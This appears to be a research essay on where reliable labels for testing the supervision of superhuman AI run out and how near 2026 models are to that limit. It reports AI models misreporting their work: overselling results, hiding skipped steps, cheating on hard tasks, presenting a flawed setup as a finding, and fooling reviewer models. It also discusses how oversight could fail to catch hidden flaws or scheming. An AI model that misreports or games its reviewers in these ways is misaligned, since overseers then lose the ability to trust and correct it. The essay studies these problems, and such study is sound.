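A model can plant subtler flaws than a person would think of, so this source of labels can improve as models do. But the developer then relies on the model to plant a real flaw and report it correctly. Relying on the model is safe for a program with good tests. For a long argument about a future model's behaviour, a person would have to confirm that the altered step is worse. Confirming this is easier than finding the flaw, so planted flaws stay reliable at higher capability levels than ordinary expert labels, though probably not at every level.

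### Consistency checks

A developer can sometimes tell that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. If a model rates a chess position as winning for White, it should rate the same position with the colours swapped as winning for Black. Otherwise at least one of the two ratings is wrong, even if no human player is strong enough to say which.

The same reasoning works for probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that its successor will cheat on some task, and in a separate conversation gives a 50% chance that it won't. If the true probability of cheating is q, and the model's two answers are p and r, then its combined error satisfies

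|p − q| + |r − (1 − q)| ≥ |p + r − 1|

Here the right-hand side is 0.2, so the two answers are off by at least 20 percentage points in total, whatever the truth is. This works for a model of any ability and on any subject where questions are logically connected, including fuzzy subjects. The commenter thinks consistency checks seem useful in some domains.

But passing the check is only weak evidence that the model's answers are correct. If the model had answered 5% and 95%, the right-hand side would be zero, even if the true probability of cheating were 95%. More elaborate checks make it harder, but not impossible, for a model to be both wrong and consistent. An over-optimistic researcher can have coherent beliefs about AI safety, and a model that reproduced those beliefs would be coherent too.

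Agreement between models has the same weakness. If two judges each wrongly accept 10% of bad answers, both will accept only 1% of them when their mistakes are independent, but 10% when they make the same mistakes, in which case the second judge adds nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their AI judges accepted 98.7% of the outputs that the other accepted, but they don't count this as independent confirmation because different language models tend to make similar errors.

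Yang and colleagues describe training methods that reward a model when its own repeated answers agree. A model can earn this reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. They also warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit, and more prone to shared errors, as it relies less on independent evidence. It is therefore reasonable to reject a supervision method that fails a consistency check, but passing the check is a poor reason to trust it.

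### Which of these resemble the safety report

In a 2026 forum exchange, one participant doubted that adding more training environments (settings in which a model acts and receives a score) would help with supervising superhuman models unless someone designed them for that purpose. A second participant replied that there are workarounds for getting objective answers to certain superhuman tasks, such as predicting research results or subtext. The second participant thought it plausible that environments built on such tasks would work directly for superhuman models, or that what a model learned in them would carry over. They also asked whether the first participant believed that methods discovered on some tasks would fail on others. The second participant's plan depends on whether methods transfer between tasks, and having objective answers for some tasks doesn't settle whether they do.

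Predicting research results is the more promising example for the safety report, because some of the work behind the report is making such predictions. A model might predict that its successor will cheat on fewer than 2% of a set of impossible coding tasks, and the developer could check this within a day without an expert who is better than the model. A supervision method that helped people recognize good predictions would be useful, but the test wouldn't cover the step from such results to the report's verdict.

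The mathematical results of October 2026 show that reliable labels can exist for work beyond what human experts had achieved. They share string theory's drawback as a test for the safety report, because checking a proof doesn't involve weighing incomplete evidence.

Planted flaws come closest to that kind of judgement. A developer could take a careful report on an older model and rework its experiments so that they all share one bad assumption, then see whether reviewers using a given method notice it. The subject, length and reviewers' task would be nearly the same as in real use. Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask auditors to find it.

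A planted flaw shows that the altered report is worse than the original, but not that the original reached the right conclusion. Reviewers who catch every planted flaw could still approve a report if they and its authors share a mistaken idea of what scheming would look like, because nobody would have thought to plant that mistake.

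## What "moderately superhuman" means and why the limit might lie there

The commenter thinks the shortage of similar domains with reliable answers probably "starts really biting" at around "moderately superhuman" ability, which they roughly define as "perhaps >3 sigmas smarter than John von Neumann". A sigma is a standard deviation, and von Neumann was a mathematician famous for his speed and range. The commenter is unsure about the level and offers this measure only "insofar as g makes some sense for AIs".

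### Three standard deviations above von Neumann

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. Their results in classics and French had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Even English and music had a correlation of 0.51. Spearman proposed that a common factor, g, influenced all the scores. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of mental tests. Psychologists disagree about whether g is a real mental capacity or only a summary of the correlations. The correlations could also arise because each test draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use.

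A person's g is their position relative to other people, measured in standard deviations of people's scores. On most IQ tests a standard deviation is 15 points, so someone one standard deviation above average scores 115. If scores follow a normal curve, about one person in 6 scores above 115, one in 44 above 130, and one in 740 above 145.

Nobody knows how von Neumann would have scored. For illustration, suppose he was five deviations above average. Cook's *Table of normal tail probabilities* implies that about one person in 3.5 million would be at least that far up. A model three deviations above him would be at eight, a level that about one person in 1.6 quadrillion would reach. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have ever lived. Among that many, one would expect about 115 above six deviations and probably nobody above seven. Even if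 von Neumann was only at four, the model would be at seven, a level that still only about one person in 780 billion would reach.

Cook warns that the normal curve becomes unreliable this far from the average, so these are not real odds. A more basic problem is that no human sample can show what someone at eight deviations could do. Test makers find out which score belongs at two deviations by testing a large sample of people, but there is nobody at eight deviations to test.

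Counting up from lower levels doesn't show it either, because equal steps on the scale don't have to be equal steps in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that going from an IQ of 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase as going from 85 to 100. On the illustrative figures, von Neumann was three deviations above the brightest person in a group of 44. Even if the model is the same distance above von Neumann, it wouldn't necessarily find his work as simple as he would have found that person's.

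### Whether g makes sense for AIs

Researchers can look for a common factor in AI systems by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) did this for 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variation. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single index built from 39 benchmarks predicts models' scores on the individual benchmarks very well. So a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest, and this pattern is stronger than in people.

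Part of this pattern probably comes from how companies develop models. Krakauer points out that companies design each model to improve on earlier ones, so early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything. Similarly, in a study of children aged 3 to 15, height, vocabulary and running speed would be strongly correlated because all three increase with age. Companies also train their models on much of the same text and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks.

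Krakauer partly corrected for this by comparing models from the same period on four benchmarks. The common factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The later figure comes from four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

Even if one common factor explained most of the differences among models, it would not put them on the human scale, because a model and a person could still differ in many other ways. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to be superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, and to combine real insight with surprising mistakes even within one domain. They argue that any single score for such a system depends on an arbitrary choice of how much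 each task should count.

For example, suppose a model is nine standard deviations above the average person at proving theorems and one above at weighing conflicting evidence. If the two skills count equally, the model averages five, the same as von Neumann in the illustration. It averages seven if proofs count three times as much, and three if evidence does. A developer who wants the model to write the safety report can't use any of these averages to tell how good it is at the kinds of work that go into the report. It therefore makes more sense to read "moderately superhuman" as a level of ability at the target work.

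Whether a model is superhuman also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of CheXNet, a 2017 model for detecting pneumonia, which did better than three of the four radiologists in a study. It was better than 99% of humans, since very few humans are radiologists, but it wasn't better than everyone. For testing supervision, the relevant humans are those the developer can get to provide labels. The developer can get labels from someone better than the model while the fourth radiologist is available, but loses that source if she retires, even though the model hasn't improved.

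Capability can also be described by its effects. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* proposes measuring how much faster a company's employees would have to work to be as useful for AI development as its AI systems are. The post argues for this measure over judgements of how smart a system is, which are hard to make precise and on which people disagree radically. But it acknowledges that the measure becomes less helpful once AI has made human labour obsolete, which is roughly where the commenter places the validation limit. Speed also matters less for labelling than for AI development, because a model that does expert-quality work fifty times as fast as an expert produces more work to check, but each piece is no harder to label.

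### Why the limit might be moderately above the best humans

The commenter doesn't explain why they chose this level. The best case for it has to be reconstructed from the rest of the comment and from related work, and the commenter might not accept all of it.

Ansh describes a common hope that verification is generally easier than generation. With the extra time, colleagues and hindsight they can have when labelling test questions, people should be able to label work somewhat better than they could produce. If judging work instead took as much ability as producing it, labels would become unreliable as soon as a model overtook the best experts.

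Existing knowledge goes beyond what any individual could have discovered. String theory is the work of many physicists over several decades, so its hardest results could challenge a model that is better than any one of them. This is another reason to expect the limit to lie above the best humans, even von Neumann.

These advantages probably don't extend very far, because people have to be able to follow the work. A model slightly better than the best physicists would probably rely mostly on ideas they already know, and they could learn the rest in a few days or weeks. A much better model might base an argument on fifty of its own earlier results. Physicists would have to understand those results before they could judge the argument, and the model could produce another fifty in the meantime.

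Solved problems would also become too easy. If the model answers 998 out of 1,000 correctly, a developer has only two wrong answers to test whether a supervision method catches mistakes. Those two might be careless slips, while mistakes on problems at the edge of the model's ability might come from a subtle misunderstanding, which a method that catches slips could still miss.

This argument makes it plausible that the limit lies somewhere above the best humans, but it doesn't favor three standard deviations over one or five. To get a number, someone would have to measure how much easier it is to judge work than to produce it, and how quickly that advantage disappears as the work gets harder. The figure is best understood as a rough description of a model that is clearly better than von Neumann but whose work people could still understand.

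### A different limit for each target

The argument so far treats the validation limit as a single level, but some sources of labels last longer than others, and a developer can't use every source for every target. A more careful definition begins with a target domain and the share of wrong labels that the developer is willing to tolerate. The reach of a label source is the highest level of model ability at which its labels stay within that error rate. The limit is then

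L(T, e) = the largest R(s, e) among sources s that are similar enough to T

where T is the target, e is the tolerated error rate, and R(s, e) is the reach of source s.

In the following invented example, the columns show how far a model is above the best experts, in arbitrary steps, and the entries are the percentage of labels that are wrong:

| Label source | Equal to experts | 1 step above | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
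|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proofs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Planted flaws | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Expert panels | 4 | 7 | 13 | 24 | 40 |

Suppose the developer tolerates 10% wrong labels. If the target task is proving theorems, machine-checked proofs are similar enough to it, and the labels never run out. If the target is interpreting experiments, the developer can use planted flaws, which last until the model is three steps above the experts. If the target is long-term safety strategy and only expert panels are similar enough, the labels run out when the model is one step above the experts.

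A developer who tolerates only 5% wrong labels reaches the limit for experiments at two steps, and the limit for strategy when the model merely equals the experts. At 25%, the limit for strategy rises to three steps. The labels get worse gradually, and the developer's tolerance determines when they count as too bad. The commenter's phrase "starts really biting" describes this gradual decline better than a sharp threshold would, and their exception for held-out measurements is also consistent with it.

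The right tolerance for label errors depends on what the labels are for. It can be fairly high for comparing two methods if the errors are random, but it has to be much lower if the model can predict the errors or the developer trains on the labels.

A developer can also raise its estimate of the limit by accepting less similar domains. For example, if it decided that theorem proving was similar enough to safety strategy, it could conclude that labels for safety strategy never run out. So a developer that claims to be below the limit should say which domains it accepted and why.

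A developer may also find it hard to notice that it has passed the limit. To measure how often an expert panel is wrong, it needs better labels than the panel's, which are what it is running out of. Disagreement within the panel is a useful warning sign, but it won't reveal mistakes that the experts share. Recording how often later evidence overturns the panel's labels, and whether this happens more often with each new model, would be more informative. That evidence might arrive within months for an experiment, but for a safety strategy it might never arrive, or arrive only after the strategy had failed.

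### The case for an earlier limit

Carlsmith uses an analogy to cast doubt on how far groups, time and AI assistance can extend human judgement. He imagines a huge team of average crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, trying to evaluate a new piece of string theory. They seem unlikely to do it well, even with the job split into many small tasks and AI systems debating the important points for them. He suggests that human string theorists might be in the same position when evaluating superhuman string theory.

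The analogy is persuasive when the work is far beyond the evaluators' ability, but it may be weaker for a moderately superhuman model. The crowd workers lack years of physics training, which string theorists judging a slightly better model would have. If that is the main reason the crowd workers fail, the analogy shows only that help stops working at some point, which the commenter already accepts.

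If crowd workers fail mainly because they lack ability, the analogy suggests that the limit is lower than the commenter thinks. Suppose string theorists are typically three standard deviations above the average crowd worker. That gap, already too large for the crowd workers to overcome, is the same as the proposed gap between von Neumann and the model, and nearly all real evaluators will be further behind the model than he would be.

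Researchers could test which explanation is better by recruiting very able people with no background in a subject, along with trained people of more ordinary ability, and asking both groups to judge the same expert-level work with the same AI assistance. If the able beginners did well after a few weeks of study, that would suggest that lack of training is the main obstacle but can be overcome. Researchers could then widen the gap, for example by having schoolchildren, undergraduates and doctoral students judge the work, to see how quickly accuracy falls. A steep fall over small gaps would be evidence for an earlier limit. The experiment would cover only gaps between humans, so researchers would still have to extrapolate to models better than any human.

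Carlsmith also mentions a 2020 experiment in which the research organization Ought split coding tasks into pieces, which turned out to be less efficient than having one person do the whole task. He expects it will often be hard to evaluate a paper paragraph by paragraph, too. The conclusion of the safety report has this problem, because each paragraph could be reasonable while the report as a whole gives too much weight to experiments that share the same bad assumption.

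For some kinds of work, reliable labels may be scarce even at human level. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for his pessimism about alignment, complaining that people in the effective altruism movement had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, a more optimistic researcher. Both were human and, in Yudkowsky's view, honest, yet people still couldn't tell who was right. Leike's team at Anthropic, as described earlier, also struggled to find suitable labelled fuzzy tasks, even though its models weren't yet clearly superhuman.

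Reviewers may also find a model's research harder to judge than equally good research by a colleague. Carlsmith notes that people often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, which partly makes up for weaknesses in their judgement of the work itself. They may have much less such evidence about a model, so labels based on reading its work could become unreliable before the model is better than the experts.

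These points are strongest for conceptual research. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating experimental science, and that evaluating alignment research at the level of top human experts is much easier than evaluating strongly superhuman research. One could reasonably think that reliable labels for safety strategy run out at or below human level and still agree with the commenter about experimental work.

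### The case for a later limit

The evaluators could also improve. The case for a moderately superhuman limit assumes that experts will eventually be unable to follow the model's work, but those experts will have help from AI systems that will keep getting better. As they do, the standard of "better than the best humans" will rise. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* holds the standard fixed by comparing models only with experts who use AI systems released by January 2023. Otherwise, an expert could match the AI by leaving everything to it, and the comparison would be meaningless.

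A developer would want the experts who label test questions to have the best help they can trust. For instance, they could label this year's questions with help from last year's model, which the developer had already tested on work that people could check. If each model is only slightly better than the last, the experts and their assistant might never fall far behind the newest model. But mistakes could accumulate. If each generation introduced errors into 2% of the labels that were still correct, and nobody found them, nearly 10% would be wrong after five generations. The newest model might also predict these errors easily, because its developer trained it in much the same way as the assistants that made them.

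Carlsmith gives an economic reason to expect better evaluation tools. Companies that want AI to do biology, product design or business strategy need to know whether its work is any good, so they have strong incentives to develop such tools. He cautions that the tools may arrive too late to help with alignment, and that alignment research may be harder to evaluate than these other kinds of work.

A developer could measure how long specialists take, with the best available help, to understand the most advanced work of each new model. If that time stays at a few days while the models improve, the specialists are keeping up and the limit is probably higher than the commenter guessed. If it grows from days to months, they are falling behind. The developer would have to test the specialists' understanding, for example by asking them to find planted flaws, because a good explanation from an AI assistant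 can make people think they understand more than they do.

Another part of the argument is that developers will run out of solved problems that are hard enough. This may not hold where a machine can check the answers. In mathematics, at least, the supply of such problems can grow as models improve.

People who expect an earlier limit can accept this and still doubt that it helps with the safety report. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems might one day produce theorems about alignment for a computer to check. As with other formal proofs, someone would still have to check that the definitions captured what people mean by, say, an AI system pursuing a hidden goal. Carlsmith counts that as conceptual work. If the definition left out an important kind of scheming, a valid proof that the successor met it would be falsely reassuring.

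The disagreement is therefore mostly about which domains are similar enough. A developer could test this by ranking twenty supervision methods on machine-checked problems that are too hard for any human, then ranking them again, with the same model, on fuzzy tasks that experts can still label well. If the rankings largely agree, and still do as models improve, machine-checked problems could help the developer choose a method after the expert labels run out. If the best methods for proofs are no better than average on the fuzzy tasks, more theorems won't raise the limit for the safety report.

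## How near the systems of 2026 are to the limit

If the validation limit differs between kinds of work, models may have passed it in some and still be well below it in others. People may have trouble judging a model's work because the record of what an agent did is too long for anyone to read, because grading it takes more specialist time than anyone will pay for, or because specialists can't follow it however much time and money they have. Only the last of these means that the model has reached the limit. Length and cost make everyday supervision harder, but a developer testing a supervision method needs labels for only a few hundred cases and can usually pay for those.

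### What researchers reported, and how far models have come since

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger (2025) argues that overseeing a system smarter than oneself is hard because the overseer has no way to get ground truth. In November 2025, he thought that nobody had really met this problem yet and that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. A model's help made some long, complex transcripts much easier to check, but only because the model under review was "doing a lot of stuff".

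In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike similarly said that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what models wrote, which they relied on to create training data and evaluate progress. Without it, he expected the work to feel like improving the score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". But Claude was by then doing most of his team's transcript reading, so people left unread many transcripts that they could have judged.

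Leike also expects his team to be able to follow the work of an automated researcher as good as they are, because alignment research is their own field. That is reasonable for a model at their level, but it doesn't establish how much better the model could get before they could no longer follow its work.

In April, however, Ryan Greenblatt, who probably wrote the 2023 comment, reported in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. On very difficult tasks, they quite often cheated without making this clear. These problems were worst on work that a program couldn't easily check. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. Yet when he asked a model whether it had followed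 all of its instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't.

Greenblatt could understand these faults once he found them, so they don't show that the models have passed the limit. But he often noticed them only after thinking that the work was going well, and there may be others he never noticed. He also said that his use was unusual because he gave the models large tasks and left them unsupervised for long stretches. He gave a 70% chance that the problems on tasks like his would shrink greatly within a year, but thought similar problems would very likely persist on work where experts often disagree and checking the work isn't much easier than doing it.

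Models have improved a lot since these three wrote. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, by November 2026 they would have grown about tenfold since Hubinger's post, sevenfold since Leike's and nearly fourfold since Greenblatt's.

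The horizons of individual models suggest a smaller rise. The AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in the month of Hubinger's post. A year later, the best public models reached up to 27 hours, five to six times as long, though on a new and harder set of tasks. Opus 4.6, the newer of Greenblatt's two models, came in between. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, it could solve 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

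These figures are rough. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian adds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were nearly all equally hard for models. Recent horizons are far above that range, so this distortion shouldn't affect the comparison much.

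A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean the work is harder to understand. A model that can do 27 hours of routine programming gives a reviewer more to read than one that can do five, but each part may be just as easy to understand.

### Work that takes too long or costs too much to judge

Long records of an agent's work make supervision difficult, but developers can still test it. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps to complete a task and one step is harmful. A reviewer who reads 200 steps at random has a 2% chance of seeing it, but one who reads every step might recognize it immediately. The developer could pay people to read a few dozen such records in full, then use their findings to measure how often a faster method, such as a model's summary, misses the harmful step.

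Cost is already a problem for people who measure capabilities. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper bound on the model's ability. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that estimates depend more on the details of the analysis as models solve more of the tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%.

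METR could write harder tasks, but it also needs to know how long people take to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two people to do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work. This could easily cost more than a million dollars, on top of the cost of writing the tasks.

However, a shortage of hard tasks with human timings doesn't have to mean a shortage of labels. If a program can check the answers, it can do so as easily for a 32-hour task as for a one-hour task. Testing a supervision method requires right answers and a model that sometimes gets them wrong, but not human timings.

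Grading open-ended work is expensive because specialists have to do it by hand. Models could do it much more cheaply, but they aren't yet good substitutes. Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better human work.

Greenblatt had related problems when he asked one copy of a model to review another's work. Some write-ups convinced the reviewer that the model had accomplished something it hadn't, occasionally even when he told the reviewer to look for exactly that kind of cheating. When the model cheated, it achieved less but its work looked better, so the reviewer's verdict could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. Such verdicts would make poor labels, because their errors favour whatever the model does to look good.

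### Checkable and open-ended work

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. If this is right, models are improving fastest on verifiable tasks, where labels are least likely to run out. Experts would also stay ahead of models for longer on open-ended tasks, where developers depend on experts for labels.

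There is good evidence of a gap between AI progress on tasks that are easy to check and progress on tasks that are harder to check. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

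*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios probably exaggerate the effect of checkability, because the projections aren't direct measurements and real company work differs from benchmarks in other ways, such as how much background a model has to find for itself.

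It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a METR task in which models designed new tests of AI systems. METR staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. But models are evidently improving at this work too, as METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

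Some of the apparent gap may come from errors in the labels. Random label errors shrink measured differences, which makes progress on open-ended work look slower than it is. But they wouldn't explain why Epoch AI's staff can see obvious mistakes in models' output.

### Where models have passed the experts

Mathematics is the clearest case, because machine-checked proofs provide labels for results that no human expert had reached. Programming is similar when people can measure what a program does. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes an evaluation in which AI agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs. Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 tasks, as scored by tests the agents couldn't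 see.

A more surprising example is the choice of experiments, which people often regard as a matter of taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but the same coding agent carried them all out, so differences in programming skill did not affect the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever ran out first.

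Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each problem, and compared each model with the best expert attempt. They measured how much computing a model needed to reach the same score. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's real advantage could be small. Each problem had only three experts on average, so the best of them wasn't necessarily among the best in the world. The result falls far short of showing that a model is three standard deviations above von Neumann at choosing experiments.

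The pace of improvement depends on the measure. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores double only every 14.6 months, with no sign of recent acceleration. Both can be true if extra computing adds little to the score, because a slightly better score may then represent a large saving in computing.

Reliable labels are still available here because each problem has a score that doesn't depend on human judgment. A developer could use such problems to test supervision, for instance by showing people two experiments that a model proposes and asking which to run next. The developer would then run both and see which led to a better score. The test covers less than research as a whole, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves. It also wouldn't show whether the model's explanation of its success was right.

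In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt describes a similar pattern across AI research. He expects models to be "incredibly superhuman" at work with very short feedback loops, such as writing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. He expects them to be pretty good at the rest of research, and thinks this is already visible. He estimates that current models can match mediocre machine learning researchers, which he says isn't very useful because companies want good ones.

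### Where experts can still grade the work

AI systems still do much of a research organization's work below a standard that its staff can recognize and apply. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee. Staff would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

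One of the mistakes resembles what could go wrong in the safety report. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. Someone who read only the conclusion might have believed it, but Epoch AI's staff saw that the setup was flawed.

In the November round, Hong again found that no model met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would.

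No model passed, partly because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts on most first attempts. The remaining tasks are useful for testing supervision because models make real mistakes on them that experts can find.

But faults are easiest to see in work below one's own standard. Epoch AI's results don't show whether its staff would recognize a research plan better than any they could write. Graders using a standard based on good human work might even mark such a plan down for leaving out steps that a better approach doesn't need. Hubinger's statement therefore still seems to hold for most of this work a year later, but the evidence for reliable grading will weaken as models approach the staff's own level.

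### Where good labels were scarce from the start

In Baig and colleagues' test of research proposals, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the other models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Because the test is small, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the scores barely distinguish one model from another. On 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time.

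Good labels are scarce here even though the work is not superhuman. Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the researchers understood them well enough to discuss them in detail. Some disagreements came from misreading, which discussion could fix. Others came from different expectations of how well a technique would work.

Philosophical argument has the same difficulty. When METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 in September, one of its five tasks used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human ratings are a reasonable standard while models are clearly worse at scoring these arguments, but they would be much less useful for telling whether a model had become better than the raters.

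*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses later publications as the standard to try to avoid asking for opinions. Six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, and the researchers compared these with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. As with other tests based on finished research, a model with much better ideas than the people in a field would also score badly.

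Even within one subject, some judgements have much better labels than others. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models could design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Researchers largely agree on what makes a study sound but much less on which questions deserve one, so a developer could more easily find labels for supervising study design than the choice of question.

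METR recently faced this problem at the scale of a whole company when it tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check this estimate, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even METR's researchers, who had seen that evidence, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

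## Supervision after reliable labels run out

Past the validation limit, a developer can no longer test a supervision method on tasks like the one it cares about. The developer can decline to use the model for that work. Otherwise, it has to rely on what it learned while it still had labels, such as how a method's performance changed as models improved, or on evidence that doesn't require anyone to judge the work itself.

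### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

Researchers study weak-to-strong generalization with this situation in mind. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained small supervisor models on true answers, had them label new examples, and trained larger models on those labels. The largest model used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

The results varied widely by task. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even from very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when they were close to their supervisor in size, but almost nothing from the smallest supervisors. When the task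 was to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This result is the most worrying for alignment, because RLHF uses such predictions to steer a model's behaviour.

With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it on chess. A developer who had tested only language tasks would therefore expect the method to keep working past the limit, but testing only chess would lead them to expect it to fail. They would need labels for the target to find out which of the two it resembles.

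Past the limit, the developer can't calculate the performance gap recovered, because it depends on true answers, but can still measure how often the student disagrees with its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and the student disagrees with it on 25% of them. Exactly one of the two is right on each question where they disagree. The same rate of disagreement is therefore consistent with a student accuracy as low as 35%, if the supervisor is right every time they disagree, or as high as 85%, if the student is.

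Even deciding when to stop training can depend on true answers. Burns and colleagues found that students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to copy their supervisors' mistakes. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than using the weak labels to choose when to stop. They call stopping at the best moment "cheating" because finding it requires true answers.

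Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But those supervisors were small models, whose mistakes may be hard for a large model to imitate. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour very clearly, which would make human mistakes easier to copy. They also note that their students were pretrained on a great deal of human-level work. Superhuman skills may be harder to draw out because the training text contains no examples of them. Both differences probably make the 2023 results more favourable than those a developer would see once reliable labels run out.

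### Methods found by AI researchers

Anthropic set copies of Claude to work on this problem, and they did much better than people had, at least on the data the copies used. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat data and recovered 23% of the gap. According to Anthropic, the copies of Claude recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The student had 4 billion parameters and the supervisor had half a billion.

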